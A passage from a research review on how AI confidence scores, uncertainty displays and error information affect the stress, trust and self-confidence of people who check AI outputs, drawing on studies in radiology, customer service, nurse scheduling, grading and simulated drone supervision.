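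Yu and colleagues estimated how much of transparency's effect on trust came through the appraisals. Holding gender, age and education constant, they found that transparency was associated with 0.531 points more challenge, and each point of challenge with 0.294 points more trust, which multiply to 0.156. Transparency was also associated with 0.284 points less threat, and each point of threat with 0.312 points less trust, which multiply to 0.089. Together, the two paths account for 0.245 of the total effect of 1.528 points, or about 16%, so most of the extra trust came about in some other way. This split is uncertain because people rated their appraisals and their trust in the same questionnaire, and trust may have shaped the appraisals instead.

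Transparency had less effect on people who said they knew a lot about AI. Yu and colleagues estimate its effect on threat as −1.526 plus 0.291 for each point of self-rated knowledge. Transparency therefore lowers threat by 0.65 points for someone at 3 on the knowledge scale and raises it by 0.22 points for someone at 6, though they do not show that the increase differs from zero. The effect on challenge shrinks from 0.67 points to 0.06 over the same range. They conclude that people with less knowledge overestimate AI, but they did not measure how good the AI was, so they can't tell who overestimated it. Participants also rated their knowledge after reading the scenario, and a clear explanation may have made some of them feel more knowledgeable.

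These results suggest that information about an AI can make work with it seem more of a challenge and less of a threat. They apply only indirectly to confidence displays. The participants imagined the job and did not check any forecasts. The transparent system explained its reasoning, which might reassure people in a way that a confidence figure such as "60%" does not. The questions were about "AI-involved work" in general. One of the four threat items was about whether such work seemed long and tiresome, which is closer to fatigue than to worry, and none measured how tense people felt.

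### When people's confidence follows the AI's

A confidence score might also directly change a coping resource. In *As Confidence Aligns*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 270 people to predict from a short profile whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants made 40 predictions alone, 40 with an AI and 40 more alone, and rated their confidence in their own answer each time. The AI was right 80% of the time and reported an average confidence of 80.4%, so it was close to well calibrated. Participants working alone were right about 64% of the time.

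While people worked with the AI, their average self-confidence moved closer to the AI's by about 0.4 standard deviations. Some people became more confident and others less. The shift weakened but did not disappear after they stopped working with the AI. Their accuracy stayed about the same.

Participants had one of three roles. Some received the AI's advice and made the final decision. Others were partners with the AI, and the more confident answer became the decision. The rest were supervisors, who watched the AI's prediction take effect automatically. Li and colleagues found no significant difference between the roles, so simply seeing the AI's confidence may be enough. But the supervisors weren't exercising full oversight, because they couldn't intervene.

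Half of the participants learned after each case whether they had been right. Their confidence moved less towards the AI's than the other half's did, and the shift was no longer significant once they worked alone again. A tutor who never finds out whether an accepted grade was correct is more like the participants without feedback, so the AI's confidence might affect the tutor more strongly and for longer.

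This matters for appraisal because people weigh their self-confidence, among other things, against a demand. Suppose the new tutor in the earlier example spends a week with an AI that reports 90% confidence in most grades. If this makes the tutor more self-confident, they might rate their resources at 5 instead of 4, and the 60% exam would seem less threatening, even though they would be no better at grading. An AI that usually reports low confidence could likewise lower a capable tutor's self-confidence and make ordinary checking feel like a threat. Li and colleagues measured neither stress nor appraisal, so this link is an inference.

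During the stage with the AI, 201 of the 270 participants were overconfident but still less confident than the AI, so moving closer to its confidence took them further from their real accuracy. Before the AI appeared, more accurate people tended to be slightly more confident (a correlation of 0.17). That correlation was close to zero during the stage with the AI and afterwards. A reviewer in this position might feel able to cope when they aren't.

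Two limits of the experiment affect this argument. Every group worked with the AI in the second stage, so no group made all 120 predictions alone for comparison, and practice may explain some of the change. The results also concern average confidence over 40 cases, so they don't show that a single score of 60% lowers a person's confidence about that case.

Cau and Spano (2025) later found signs of the same process in the second of two studies in *Beyond Awareness*, in which 159 people made similar income predictions. People who answered first and then saw the AI's advice became more accurate, and their confidence matched their accuracy better than that of people without AI. They attribute this to people copying the AI's answers and confidence rather than judging its advice critically. Participants who enjoy demanding thinking reported feeling more positive about their decisions and thinking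 more highly of their own skill, but they were not more accurate.

### Time pressure before people know the system

Time is another coping resource, and a small experiment suggests that it matters when people lose it. In *Trust the AI, Doubt Yourself*, Shajari, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 30 computing students work with an AI agent that played Pac-Man. The agent stopped roughly every 50 steps to ask which way to go. In one five-minute round, participants could take as long as they liked to answer. In another, the agent ignored any answer that took longer than five seconds. Half started with the unlimited round and half with the timed one.

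Afterwards, 8 of the 15 people who had started with the time limit agreed that their self-confidence had decreased, compared with none of the 15 who had started without it (p = 0.002). Trust in the agent rose by a similar amount in both groups.

Everyone experienced the time limit, so the difference comes from the order of the rounds, not from time pressure itself. Self-confidence did not clearly fall across all 30 people. Shajari and colleagues suggest that those who began without a limit had time to learn how their advice helped the agent. In terms of appraisal, they had built up familiarity before the demand increased. However, participants answered the questionnaire only once, after both rounds. Those who began with the time limit had just finished an easy round, so they may instead have judged the rushed one more harshly by comparison.

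The result comes from a single agree-or-disagree item, the study did not measure tension, and advising an agent in a game carries little responsibility. Still, it suggests that new tutors should first see the confidence scores in an ordinary week, before using them close to a deadline, which would cost a university little to try.

### Changing the appraisal

If strain depends partly on how people judge a demand, it might be possible to reduce it without changing the job. *Stress arousal reappraisal* teaches people to interpret a racing heart as the body preparing to perform rather than as a sign that they are failing. On the circle of feelings, it aims to make arousal more pleasant, or at least more useful, without lowering it.

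Jeremy Jamieson and colleagues reported in 2016 that reappraisal improved students' performance in classroom exams and reduced their anxiety about being evaluated. In 2022 they reported better feelings, hormonal responses and academic performance among community college students. Yeager and colleagues (2022) combined reappraisal with the idea that people can develop their abilities, which they call a *synergistic mindsets* intervention. These trials are the main reason to think that appraisals can be changed, but the participants were students facing tests of their own ability, whereas reviewers judge the work of another person or a machine.

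Hase and colleagues also describe a less encouraging follow-up by Behnke and colleagues (2024), who adapted the synergistic mindsets approach for competitive video game players. The players practised it for two weeks. In this fairly large, preregistered study, the researchers found no relationship between the players' challenge or threat states and their performance. Even if training changes how reviewers appraise a doubtful case, it may not help them catch more errors.

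The wording of a task can also affect how people appraise it. McGreary and colleagues (2020) gave elite junior cricketers instructions designed to produce either a challenge or a threat state. All 10 players in the challenge group then completed a batting task successfully, compared with 1 of 10 in the threat group. An effect this large in a sample of 20 needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it. Chen and Qu (2023) found that describing a task in terms of losses instead of gains increased threat appraisals, which were associated with worse working memory, but did not change challenge appraisals. This again suggests that the two kinds of appraisal are separate. A tutor might also worry more about an answer labelled "40% likely to be wrong" than one labelled "60% likely to be right", although the two labels give the same information.

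Employers should note that reappraisal doesn't reduce an unmanageable workload. A tutor with twenty minutes to check sixty doubtful exams may feel threatened because they have judged the situation correctly. Teaching the tutor to welcome a racing heart might make the work more bearable, but most of the exams would still go unread.

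## What experiments with AI confidence displays have found

Appraisal theory explains how the same score could worry one reviewer and motivate another, but not which reaction is more common. Researchers could test whether confidence scores raise or lower strain by showing the same AI outputs to two groups of reviewers, with scores for only one group, and then asking everyone how tense they feel. The four closest experiments each lack part of this design. Researchers asked clinicians how stressed they were in one, measured the workload of people answering customer emails in another, interviewed hospital staff about uncertain forecasts in a third, and recorded people's decisions but not their feelings in the fourth. In all four, participants used an AI's output to make decisions themselves, so the results apply only indirectly to people who oversee a system.

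### Stress ratings from clinicians

*Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* contains the most direct evidence, because participants rated their own stress. They were 28 healthcare professionals in the United States, about 60% of them radiologists, who diagnosed ultrasound images of breast tissue as healthy, benign or malignant. After ten images without help, they worked through four stages of ten images each with an AI system that was right about 81% of the time. Each stage added something to the screen:

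1. the AI's diagnosis
2. a probability for each of the three possible diagnoses
3. the suspected location of the tumour
4. markings for the areas where the AI had high or low confidence in that location

After each stage, participants answered two questions, "How stressed were you?" and "How mentally demanding was the task?", on five-point scales from very low to very high. The table compares the later stages with the stage where they saw only the diagnosis.

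| What the stage added | Change in stress | Change in mental demand |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities | +0.21 (p = 0.185) | −0.04 (p = 0.822) |
| Tumour location | +0.39 (p = 0.015) | −0.18 (p = 0.262) |
| Confidence in the location | +0.21 (p = 0.185) | −0.11 (p = 0.501) |

The first row is the best test of confidence information because the probabilities were the only addition. An average increase of 0.21 among 28 people is equivalent to about six of them each moving up one point on the scale. The reported figures imply a 95% confidence interval from about −0.1 to 0.5, so the probabilities may have lowered stress very slightly, left it unchanged or raised it by up to about half a point.

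Stress rose significantly only when participants saw the tumour location as well as the probabilities. The paper concludes that AI confidence scores raised stress, but these ratings don't support a claim that broad. If confidence information were the cause, one would expect the most stress in the last stage, which showed the most confidence information, but the increase there was no larger than with probabilities alone. The increase with tumour location (p = 0.015) would also not be significant after the usual correction for six comparisons, which requires a p-value below about 0.008.

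All participants went through the stages in the same order. They had diagnosed 40 images by the end of the tumour-location stage and may have been tired. They may also have found some sets of images harder than others. Practice could have had the opposite influence and hidden a larger effect. An experiment that varied the order between participants could separate these influences from the effect of the display.

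Stress was low to begin with, at about 1.1 on the scale. No patient's treatment depended on the answers, and according to the paper, the experiment lacked the emotional involvement and pressure of a clinic. A radiologist signing off a real scan might react more strongly to a probability of 60%, or might be more grateful for it.

Older participants reported less stress and less mental demand than younger ones. The paper suggests that experience made the work easier for them. But experience was significantly related to mental demand and not to stress, so something else about age may explain the difference in stress.

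### Decimals and traffic lights

*Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Based Decision Support Systems* (Markus, Borowski and Isenhardt, 2026) compared two ways of showing an AI's confidence. The 104 participants, about half of them students, played customer service staff at a company that sells Wi-Fi adapters. For each of ten emails, an AI ranked eight ready-made replies by how likely they were to fit, and the participant chose one. Fifty-three participants saw a decimal such as 0.50 beside each reply, and the other 51 saw a coloured traffic light.

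Participants knew that the AI's top choice was right 80% of the time. For the two emails where it was wrong, the correct reply was the AI's second choice. A yellow light or a decimal below 0.80 marked the top choice as doubtful.

Afterwards, everyone completed the *NASA Task Load Index* (NASA-TLX), a common workload questionnaire scored from 0 to 100. The average was 31.9 with traffic lights and 27.3 with decimals. The difference was not statistically significant (t(102) = 1.84), and its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.4 to 9.6. The lights may have made no difference to workload or added almost ten points. They are unlikely to have made the work much easier, although Markus and colleagues had thought a simpler display might.

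Neither display consistently led to more correct answers. For one email, the top two replies were shown with either decimals of 0.50 and 0.24 or a yellow and a red light. With decimals, 51 of 53 people answered correctly, compared with 43 of 51 with lights, perhaps because the red light discouraged some people from choosing the right reply. For another email, the decimals were 0.57 and 0.43, and both lights were yellow. With lights, 45 of 51 people answered correctly, compared with 35 of 53 with decimals.

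Markus and colleagues suggest that the lights may have been more demanding because two yellow lights leave the choice to the person, while one of two decimals is always higher. If so, a display could improve people's decisions and add to their load for the same reason. The tutor, shown two equally likely grades, would have a reason to read the exam closely but also one more decision to make. This explanation is a guess made after seeing the results, and the questionnaire came too late to link load to any particular email.

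Everyone in this experiment saw a confidence display, so it can't show whether a display is better or worse than none. An earlier plan, *Investigating the Impact of Confidence Scores in AI-Based Decision Support Systems* (Markus, Daling and colleagues, 2025), included a third group without a display and load ratings before and after people worked with the AI. That design would have tested the two predictions much more directly. A group without a display matters because checking an AI's work can be unpleasant even without one. In the 2025 grading workshops, nobody saw a certainty score during the grading task, and some participants told Faas and colleagues they felt frustrated, stressed or uncertain.

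### Uncertain forecasts on a hospital ward

*Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* includes a version without uncertainty information. The 16 participants were 12 ward managers or assistant ward managers who plan shifts and four nurses, all working at a hospital. They used a prototype with AI forecasts of patients' care needs and staff absences over the next 30 days.

Each participant tried three versions. One showed the forecast as a plain line. Another added a pale band around the line showing the range of likely values, so a wider band meant a less certain forecast. The last version also let participants compare the previous month's forecasts with what had happened.

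After each version, participants rated their confidence in their decisions from 1 to 7. The average was 5.00 with the plain line, 3.94 with the band, and 4.44 with the band and the past forecasts. Only the difference between the plain line and the band was statistically significant (p = 0.006). Participants did about equally well with each version on the questions all three shared, so the drop in confidence did not reflect worse performance.

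The drop in confidence could be healthy if participants had been too sure of the forecast, but it may have come from confusion as much as from informed caution, because most of them misread the band. On a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed days and wrongly chosen days, participants averaged at least 0.94 when they picked out the days that needed action, but between 0.28 and 0.50 when they had to find the days on which the forecast was most or least certain. Many looked for the highest or lowest point of the band instead of its width, even after reading a note on how to interpret it.

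When the band was on the screen, participants had to answer two extra questions about uncertainty before they rated their confidence. These were the hardest questions in the study, and struggling with them may also have made participants feel less sure in general.

Of 44 excerpts from comments about the uncertainty display or its explanation, the researchers classed 23 as negative, 16 as neutral and five as positive. Most complaints concerned the display's practical use, and one participant asked, "what do I do with the uncertainty?" Another suggested that planners could schedule spare staff for days when the forecast of absences was uncertain. A third thought the display would mainly help people who were new to the job.

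These reactions partly support the prediction that confidence information adds strain. A band that people can't read is an extra demand, and if they don't know what to do about it, it adds nothing to their coping resources. However, no questionnaire in the study measured stress or tension. The frustration with the uncertainty display that the paper mentions is an interpretation of the comments, and overall user experience ratings did not differ significantly between the versions. People can also get used to an unfamiliar chart, and one participant already felt a little more confident by the third version.

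### Confident advice in logic puzzles

In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, a study for the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues examined what happens when an AI's confidence doesn't match its correctness. They gave 184 people 20 difficult logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. Participants first answered alone, then saw a simulated AI's advice, labelled as high, medium or low confidence, and could change their answer.

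The researchers scripted the AI to be right in ten of the 20 puzzles. In eight puzzles, its confidence matched its advice, high when the advice was right and low when it was wrong. In seven, the reverse was true, and in the other five its confidence was medium. Participants' accuracy rose by 20 percentage points after the advice when the confidence matched, and by only 2 points when it did not.

People accepted wrong advice more readily when the AI seemed confident, and they kept their own wrong answers when the AI gave the right answer with low confidence. Fregosi and colleagues measured the second mistake with a ratio that is above 1 if people kept a wrong answer more often than they switched to the right one. The ratio was 0.54 when the AI's confidence matched the correctness of its advice and 6.29 when it did not.

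Fregosi and colleagues call the two sets of puzzles "calibrated" and "miscalibrated", but calibration usually describes many outputs together. By this experiment's standard, the 14 wrong grades at 90% confidence in the earlier example would count as miscalibrated, although that system was perfectly calibrated. The results show how much harm a confident error can do, but not how a well-calibrated system compares with a badly calibrated one. Participants also saw the same puzzles in the same order, so some of the gap between the two sets may come from differences in difficulty.

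The experiment can't show how the advice made people feel. Participants rated its usefulness from 1 to 4, and the average was 2.48 for high-confidence advice and 1.87 for low-confidence advice, but someone can find advice useful and still worry that it's wrong. Fregosi and colleagues suggest that a mismatch between confidence and correctness may have caused *cognitive dissonance*, the discomfort of holding conflicting beliefs, but they did not ask participants about discomfort.

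### Relief from other kinds of information

Two studies of related tools found that unpleasant feelings decreased. In *From Overload to Convergence* (2026), people negotiated with an AI over several issues at once. Without help, their frustration increased with the number of issues. A tool that displayed probabilities as a chart reduced frustration and, to a lesser extent, mental demand. However, the tool helped people work out a good deal and did not report how likely an AI was to be right.

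*AI-driven mental health decision support linked to clinician resilience and preparedness* asked clinicians to rate their energy, confidence, comfort, stress, uncertainty and anxiety for patient assessments with an AI tool and for those with ordinary referral information, such as a letter from a general practitioner. Their overall wellbeing was higher with the tool (4.7 versus 3.8 on a scale from 0 to 6), and they reported less stress, uncertainty and anxiety. The study compared two sources of information about patients, so the clinicians may simply have felt better prepared with the tool.

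Both results show that information can make demanding work less unpleasant when it helps people do the work. A confidence score would have to help in the same way, so it would probably bring little relief to a tutor who has to reread every exam anyway.

### What each questionnaire can establish

A *single stress rating* is quick enough to collect after every output. De Berker and colleagues collected one every few rounds in their experiment with electric shocks. The breast-cancer study asked for only one rating per ten images, so it can't show whether participants felt more stressed about images with low scores. A single rating is also ambiguous, since one person may report stress because they are worried and another because they are tired.

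NASA-TLX is broader, with six items. *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026), a study with clinicians, reproduces them in full. The mental demand item measures how much thinking, deciding and remembering a task required, not whether this was unpleasant. The frustration item measures how "insecure, discouraged, irritated, stressed, and annoyed" people felt. This combines tension with discouragement, and people might also choose a high rating because the software is slow, so a high rating shows that they disliked something, but not that they were tense.

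Researchers often report only the average of the items, which can hide the most relevant difference. In this invented example, two tutors check the same exams. A higher performance rating means the tutor thinks they did worse.

| NASA-TLX item | Absorbed tutor | Worried tutor |
|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 80 | 40 |
| Physical demand | 5 | 5 |
| Time pressure | 40 | 50 |
| Performance | 20 | 35 |
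| Effort | 75 | 40 |
| Frustration | 20 | 70 |
| Average | 40 | 40 |

Both tutors have a task load score of 40, although only one of them seems to find the work unpleasant. The customer-service experiment has the same problem because it reported only the total score. If that score was a plain average of six items, the 4.6-point gap could mean that people with traffic lights gave slightly higher ratings on every item, or that they rated their frustration almost 28 points higher and the other five items the same.

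Scores on individual items can vary separately in practice. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) compared how demanding people expected a task with AI to be with how demanding they found it. The average scores did not differ, but scores on three of the five items did. In *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026), some participants took quizzes that made them compare answers. The paper suggests that these participants saw their effort as useful rather than exhausting. A reviewer who reports high mental demand may likewise be absorbed in the work, which would fit a challenge appraisal.

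*Affect scales* ask people directly about their feelings. In the best known, the Positive and Negative Affect Schedule (PANAS), people rate how strongly they feel each of 20 emotions. The ten negative items include nervous, jittery and scared, so they measure activated negative affect more closely than NASA-TLX does. They also include guilty, ashamed and hostile, but no words for boredom or drowsiness.

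Researchers usually have people complete such a scale before and after a task, which shows whether their feelings changed but not why. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026), for example, participants judged moral dilemmas after seeing recommendations from a person, an AI or an AI that explained its reasoning. Their negative affect rose by an average of 2.17 points, but the increase was similar in all three groups, so the dilemmas themselves may have upset people.

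To isolate the effect of a confidence display, researchers would have to compare the changes in two groups:

effect of display = (after − before, with scores) − (after − before, without scores)

Suppose ratings on the negative scale rise from 14 to 17 among tutors who see scores, and from 14 to 16 among tutors who don't. The display then accounts for one point of the increase, and grading accounts for the other two. If researchers had tested only the tutors who saw scores, they might have attributed all three points to the display.

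*Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, a systematic review, covers studies that used NASA-TLX, several burnout questionnaires and the State-Trait Anxiety Inventory. Of these, the anxiety inventory comes closest to measuring the tension a reviewer might feel on seeing a low confidence score. The burnout questionnaires are less suited to this because they ask about exhaustion that builds up over weeks or months.

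### What skin and heart measures can add

*Skin conductance* reflects the activity of the sympathetic nervous system, which prepares the body for action. Researchers can record it continuously without interrupting the reviewer, so they could match each change to the score on the screen at the time.

Skin conductance, like pupil size, shows arousal but can't reliably show whether the arousal is pleasant. *Trust and Uncertainty in Strategic Interaction* (2025) claims that skin responses distinguish positive from negative emotions, and even fear from anger. That is hard to accept as a general rule, since people also sweat when they are excited.

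Heart rate is harder to interpret because the parasympathetic nervous system also affects it. In *Effects of an Unexpected and Expected Event on Older Adults’ Autonomic Arousal*, a self-driving vehicle stopped for either an expected or an unexpected reason. Passengers' skin conductance was higher after the unexpected stop, but the difference in heart rate was not statistically significant, so a study that recorded only heart rate could easily have missed the reaction.

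Physical reactions may also be weaker in people who watch a machine than in people who do the task. *Sensitivity of Physiological Measures of Acute Driver Stress*, a meta-analysis, found that stressful events had a moderate effect on heart-rate measures during manual driving (0.47 standard deviations) and almost none during automated driving (0.09). This difference is far from certain because only three studies covered automated driving, but it suggests that a small study of reviewers might find no physical change even if they felt some tension.

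Two experiments from 2025 recorded physiological signals while people used AI, but neither varied how confident the AI seemed. *Neural and Cognitive Impacts of AI* (2025) compared work with and without the AI assistant Copilot and found no significant change in heart rate, heart-rate variability or skin conductance. The paper concludes that Copilot did not affect stress, but the measures may have been too coarse to detect an effect. In *Understanding Trust Toward Human versus AI-generated Health Information* (2025), skin conductance did not differ between human and AI-generated information. Skin temperature was higher when information came from an AI or was labelled as AI-generated. The paper tentatively interprets this as a sign of arousal or stress, which is doubtful because acute stress tends to cool the fingers.

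### Slower decisions and lower trust

In the breast-cancer study, participants reacted to low confidence scores (below 90%) in ways that might look like distress. Their trust was slightly lower (by 0.16 points on a five-point scale), as was their agreement (by 0.19 points), and they took about 50% longer per image than when they saw no score. High scores made no significant difference to any of these measures.

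The score may not have caused the delay. The AI calculated the scores itself, so the images with low scores may also have been harder for people to read. A radiologist might take longer to read a blurred image with or without "65%" next to it. To rule this out, researchers would have to show the same image with different scores to different people.

Even if low confidence scores do slow people down, the extra time could be spent on useful thought. Prabhudesai and colleagues (2023) studied 17 people without special training and found that information about an AI's uncertainty led them to reason more deliberately, which reduced their overreliance on the AI. Researchers can't tell why people slowed down from response times alone. For example, three tutors might each take four minutes instead of two over an exam with a confidence score of 55%. One might be enjoying comparing an unusual solution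 with the marking guide, another might have settled on a grade but keep rereading for fear of an appeal, and the third might be trying to work out what 55% means.

People who spend longer on a task are sometimes more distressed. In *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, the time one group spent on a problem-solving task correlated strongly with their frustration (r = 0.80). The same group stayed calm during an easier task, explaining a concept. Long times may therefore be a reason to ask people how they feel, but they can't replace asking. Short times don't prove that people are calm, because some people cope by avoiding the problem.

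Lower trust is even weaker evidence of distress, since it is a judgement about the AI. If the AI is well calibrated, a tutor should trust a grade it gives with 60% confidence less than one it gives with 90%. The tutor might feel uneasy about the lower confidence, or might calmly check the work. Li and colleagues found that people's self-confidence moves towards the AI's stated confidence. Self-confidence is closer than trust to how people feel about themselves, but people can doubt their own answers without feeling tense about them.

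### How the results compare with the two predictions

The table lists what each study measured and which prediction the result favours, if either. The last two studies involved other kinds of information.

| Study | Display | Measure of feelings | Result | Prediction favoured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* | Probabilities, compared with a diagnosis only | One stress item | +0.21, not significant | Neither |
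| Same study | Probabilities and tumour location, compared with a diagnosis only | One stress item | +0.39, significant | More strain, but possibly because of the location or the fixed order |
| Markus and colleagues | Traffic lights, compared with decimals | NASA-TLX total (workload) | 31.9 and 27.3, not significant | Neither, since everyone saw a display |
| *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* | Forecast with an uncertainty band, compared with a plain line | No scale, only comments | 23 of 44 comments negative; decision confidence 3.94, compared with 5.00 | More strain, weakly |
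| Fregosi and colleagues | Confidence labels that did or did not fit the advice | None | Accuracy up by 20 points or 2 points | Neither |
| *From Overload to Convergence* | Chart of probabilities for a negotiation | NASA-TLX frustration item | Less frustration | Less strain, but the chart did not show an AI's confidence |
| *AI-driven mental health decision support linked to clinician resilience and preparedness* | AI assessment tool, compared with ordinary referrals | Six ratings, including stress and anxiety | Less stress and anxiety | Less strain, but the study did not test confidence scores |

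## How information about AI errors affects reviewers

Besides confidence scores, reviewers may get information about the AI's errors in four ways, each of which requires something different of them.

| Event | Example for the tutor | What the tutor has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Being told an error rate | "8 in 100 grades on Question 3 were wrong last year" | Decide how much to check, with no particular exam to start from |
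| Receiving a flag | A warning mark on one exam | Check that exam and judge whether the warning is right |
| Seeing the AI fail | Full points for a blank page | Correct the grade and reconsider how far to rely on the AI |
| Learning of one's own miss | A student appeals against a wrong grade that the tutor accepted | Put the grade right and come to terms with the mistake |

An error rate, a flag, a blank page given full points and a missed error all reflect on the AI's performance. Appraisal theory suggests that the missed error is the most likely to feel like a threat, because it also reflects on the reviewer's performance.

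### Error rates and blame

If 8 in 100 grades on Question 3 were wrong last year, the tutor can expect about 16 wrong grades among 200 exams, as long as the AI and the question haven't changed much. Knowing this might make the tutor sensibly cautious, or it might cause a vague worry that only rereading all 200 answers would settle. It is not known which reaction is more common, but there is some evidence on how an error rate affects the blame a reviewer may face.

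*Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (Brown University, 2025) describes an experiment by Michael Bernstein and colleagues, published in *NEJM AI* in June 2025. More than 1,300 people acted as jurors in two invented lawsuits against radiologists and decided whether the radiologist was liable. One radiologist had missed bleeding in a patient's brain, and the other had missed an abnormality in the chest of a patient who later died. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of five versions, which differed in whether the radiologist had used AI, whether the AI had found the abnormality, and whether jurors learned how often the AI was wrong.

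One of the error rates was the *false omission rate*, the share of the AI's all-clear results that are wrong. The table shows four of the brain bleed results.

| What jurors read | Share who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | Just over 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The AI also missed the bleed, and jurors learned its false omission rate | About 33% |
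| The AI found the bleed | Nearly 75% |

In this case, telling jurors the AI's error rate helped the radiologist. Bernstein suggests that people tend to think AI is perfect, and that they have more sympathy for a radiologist who contradicts it once they know it makes mistakes. That could explain sympathy for a radiologist who overruled the AI, but the drop from 50% to 33% occurred when the radiologist and the AI had agreed. Jurors may instead have reasoned that if the AI's all-clear results are rarely wrong, this bleed must have been hard to see.

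If so, a known high error rate could expose a reviewer to blame. A tutor who knew that 8 in 100 grades on Question 3 were wrong, and still accepted every grade unread, could hardly claim that the errors were unforeseen.

The reviewer's own conduct also affects the verdict. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* describes a follow-up experiment in which 282 people judged a similar case. Nearly 75% sided against a radiologist who had read the scan once, and 53% sided against one who had read it twice, according to Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*. A second reading may protect a reviewer, but it adds work to every case.

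All of these verdicts came from members of the public. The first experiment by Bernstein's team included no radiologists, so it can't show whether radiologists expect such leniency, or whether knowing an AI's error rate makes them feel safer while they work. The mock jurors also learned the error rate after the harm was done, when they only had to decide whom to blame, whereas a reviewer who sees it beforehand still has to decide what to do about it.

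### False alarms and misses

Unlike an error rate, a flag gives the reviewer something definite to do. But the tool that produces the flags can also be wrong, either by flagging a correct output (a *false alarm*) or by failing to flag an incorrect one (a *miss*). Making the tool more sensitive reduces misses but increases false alarms.

The share of flags that are false alarms also depends on the *base rate*, here the share of grades that are wrong. Suppose a tool flags 90% of wrong grades and 5% of right ones. The table shows the results for 1,000 grades from each of two AIs, a weaker one that gets 200 wrong and a stronger one that gets 20 wrong.

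| | Weaker AI | Stronger AI |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong grades with a flag | 180 | 18 |
| Right grades with a flag (false alarms) | 40 | 49 |
| Share of flags that are justified | 82% | 27% |
| Wrong grades without a flag (misses) | 20 | 2 |

The tool works equally well with both AIs, yet most of its flags are correct with the weaker AI and most are false alarms with the stronger one. A tutor who checks the stronger AI opens 67 flagged exams and finds 18 errors. The tutor may well decide that the tool is useless, although only 2 of the 933 unflagged grades are wrong. Reviewers may therefore trust the flags less after their organisation switches to a more accurate AI.

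When an AI misses a problem, the reviewer has nothing to respond to at the time, which is part of the danger. *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, a small pilot study of lung cancer detection, included four chest X-rays that showed signs of disease but that the AI labeled normal. Radiologists missed the disease 2.7% of the time when they read these X-rays without AI, and between 20.7% and 33.0% of the time when they saw the AI's incorrect result, depending on how the researchers presented it. A tutor might likewise relax when the AI flags nothing.

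### Stress when automation is unreliable

Researchers who study people working with automated systems have measured stress more thoroughly than most AI researchers have. One of their tools, the *Dundee Stress State Questionnaire*, measures three states. Task engagement covers energy, motivation and alertness. Distress combines unpleasant mood with feeling overloaded and not in control. Worry covers self-focused thoughts, low self-esteem and thoughts that interfere with the task.

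Wohleber et al. (2019), in *Vigilance and Automation*, gave this questionnaire to 131 psychology students before and after they managed four simulated drones for two hours. In one task, software drew red boxes around tanks it classified as enemy, and students had to approve or reject its selection. The software sometimes boxed a friendly tank (a false alarm) and sometimes failed to box an enemy one (a miss). In another task, students checked the software's count of diamonds on a map.

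The software's recommendations were right 86.7% of the time for 67 students and 60% of the time for the other 64. Wohleber et al. wanted a strong contrast, and they cite Wickens and Dixon (2007), who estimated from 20 studies that automation is worse than none when its reliability is below about 70%.

| Measure | 86.7% reliable | 60% reliable |
|---|---|---|
| Change in worry | No significant change | Up by 0.48 standard deviations |
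| Effect on distress | None found | None found |
| Workload afterwards (NASA-TLX, 0 to 100) | 32.3 | 39.7 |

Task engagement fell sharply in both groups. The less reliable software made the work more demanding and the students more worried, but not more distressed.

Distress seems closer to activated negative affect than worry does, despite the everyday meaning of "worry". The worry scale overlaps with mind-wandering, which is to be expected after two hours of a slow task, so the increase in worry may partly reflect students thinking about other things. The lack of distress may also be specific to this simulation. Wohleber et al. deliberately kept the pace slow and suggest that the low workload may have limited distress. They also asked students only about the last ten minutes, and any tension over an earlier mistake could have passed by then.

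Students who were more distressed judged the tanks less accurately when the software was unreliable, but tended to judge them slightly more accurately when it was reliable. Students reported their distress after the task, so struggling with it may have caused their distress.

Students also followed the software's advice on tanks less over time, even in the group where it was usually right. Wohleber et al. had expected tired students to rely on the software more. They suggest that judging the advice had itself become a chore, and that students saved effort by ignoring it.

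### Alarm fatigue

People who receive too many alarms, especially false ones, may respond more slowly or stop responding, which is known as *alarm fatigue*. A tutor who has opened fifteen flagged exams and found nothing wrong may only glance at the sixteenth, and could be bored rather than tense. Another tutor might stay on edge because any flag could matter. Counting ignored flags would identify the first tutor but would be little help in identifying the second.

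Evidence about AI flags in particular is mostly opinion. *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* surveyed 65 radiologists who used a tool that flags possible brain bleeds. About 31% said they second-guessed themselves after frequent false positives. In alarm fatigue, people usually lose faith in the alarm, but these radiologists had begun to doubt their own judgement. About 32% feared legal exposure when they overrode the AI. The mock jurors' verdicts suggest that this fear is reasonable, since jurors were harshest when the AI had found the bleed.

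The survey measured perceptions, not reading times or accuracy, so it can't show whether anyone began to ignore flags. Its questions also weren't a validated stress scale. Still, these radiologists used the tool in their ordinary work, unlike most participants in research on AI and stress.

*Radiologist burnout*, a 2026 article, argues that AI false positives add to radiologists' stress. It mentions that some institutions permanently store the AI's findings with the images. A radiologist who dismisses a flag at one of these institutions leaves a record of doing so, as would a tutor whose grading software keeps a log. The article also cites a survey in which more than half of breast-imaging specialists named fear of a lawsuit as a source of stress. That fear may have nothing to do with AI, so the effect of false alarms on stress remains plausible but largely unmeasured.

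### Seeing the AI fail

*Looks Fine to Me* tested whether seeing an AI fail visibly makes people check its other outputs more carefully, even when those outputs look fine. Thirty-six people with at least basic programming skills oversaw an AI agent that wrote code for six short tasks. In two tasks, the code was correct. In two others, it contained a silent defect, which the automatic checks did not catch. In the remaining two, it failed the checks and a comment pointed out the problem.

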